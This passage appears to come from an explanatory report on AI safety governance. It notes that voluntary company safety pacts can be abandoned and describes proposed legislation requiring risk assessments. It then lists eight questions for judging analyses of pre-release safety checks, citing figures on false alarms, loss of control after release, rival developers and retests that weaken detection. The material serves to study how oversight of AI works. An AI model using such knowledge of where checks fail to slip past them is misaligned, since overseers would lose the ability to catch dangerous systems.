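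Voluntary agreements have not filled the gap. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed safety commitments in September. The standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but a company can abandon these commitments when they become expensive. Nolan reports that Amodei's proposed legislation would make legal duties apply earlier by requiring risk assessments for internal training runs, though whether those assessments worked as checks would depend on what happened after a bad result.

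### Judging someone else's analysis

A reader can test a published analysis for errors that the running example makes visible:

1. **Does it show where the advice changes?** Raising the loss from 1,000 to 10,000 changed the advice from testing to stopping.
2. **Could the result change the decision?** With the larger loss and a 5% chance of danger, even a pass would not justify going ahead, so the test was worth nothing.
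3. **Does it count false alarms?** A check that flagged 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones prevented 38.3 of harm but destroyed 85.5 of benefit.
4. **Does it allow for lost control?** The most accurate check came after release and was worth only 4.2, compared with 23.1 for the one before internal use.
5. **Does it add up overlapping checks?** Two checks that seemed to be worth 38.9 together were worth 20.4.
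6. **Whose losses does it include?** The best check was worth 23.1 to society and nothing to a developer that bore a tenth of the loss.
7. **Does it include rivals?** The same check lost all its value once the chance that a rival would cause the harm anyway reached 73%.
8. **Does it assume that people will obey the alarm?** Allowing two retests cut the share of dangerous models caught from 75% to 42%.
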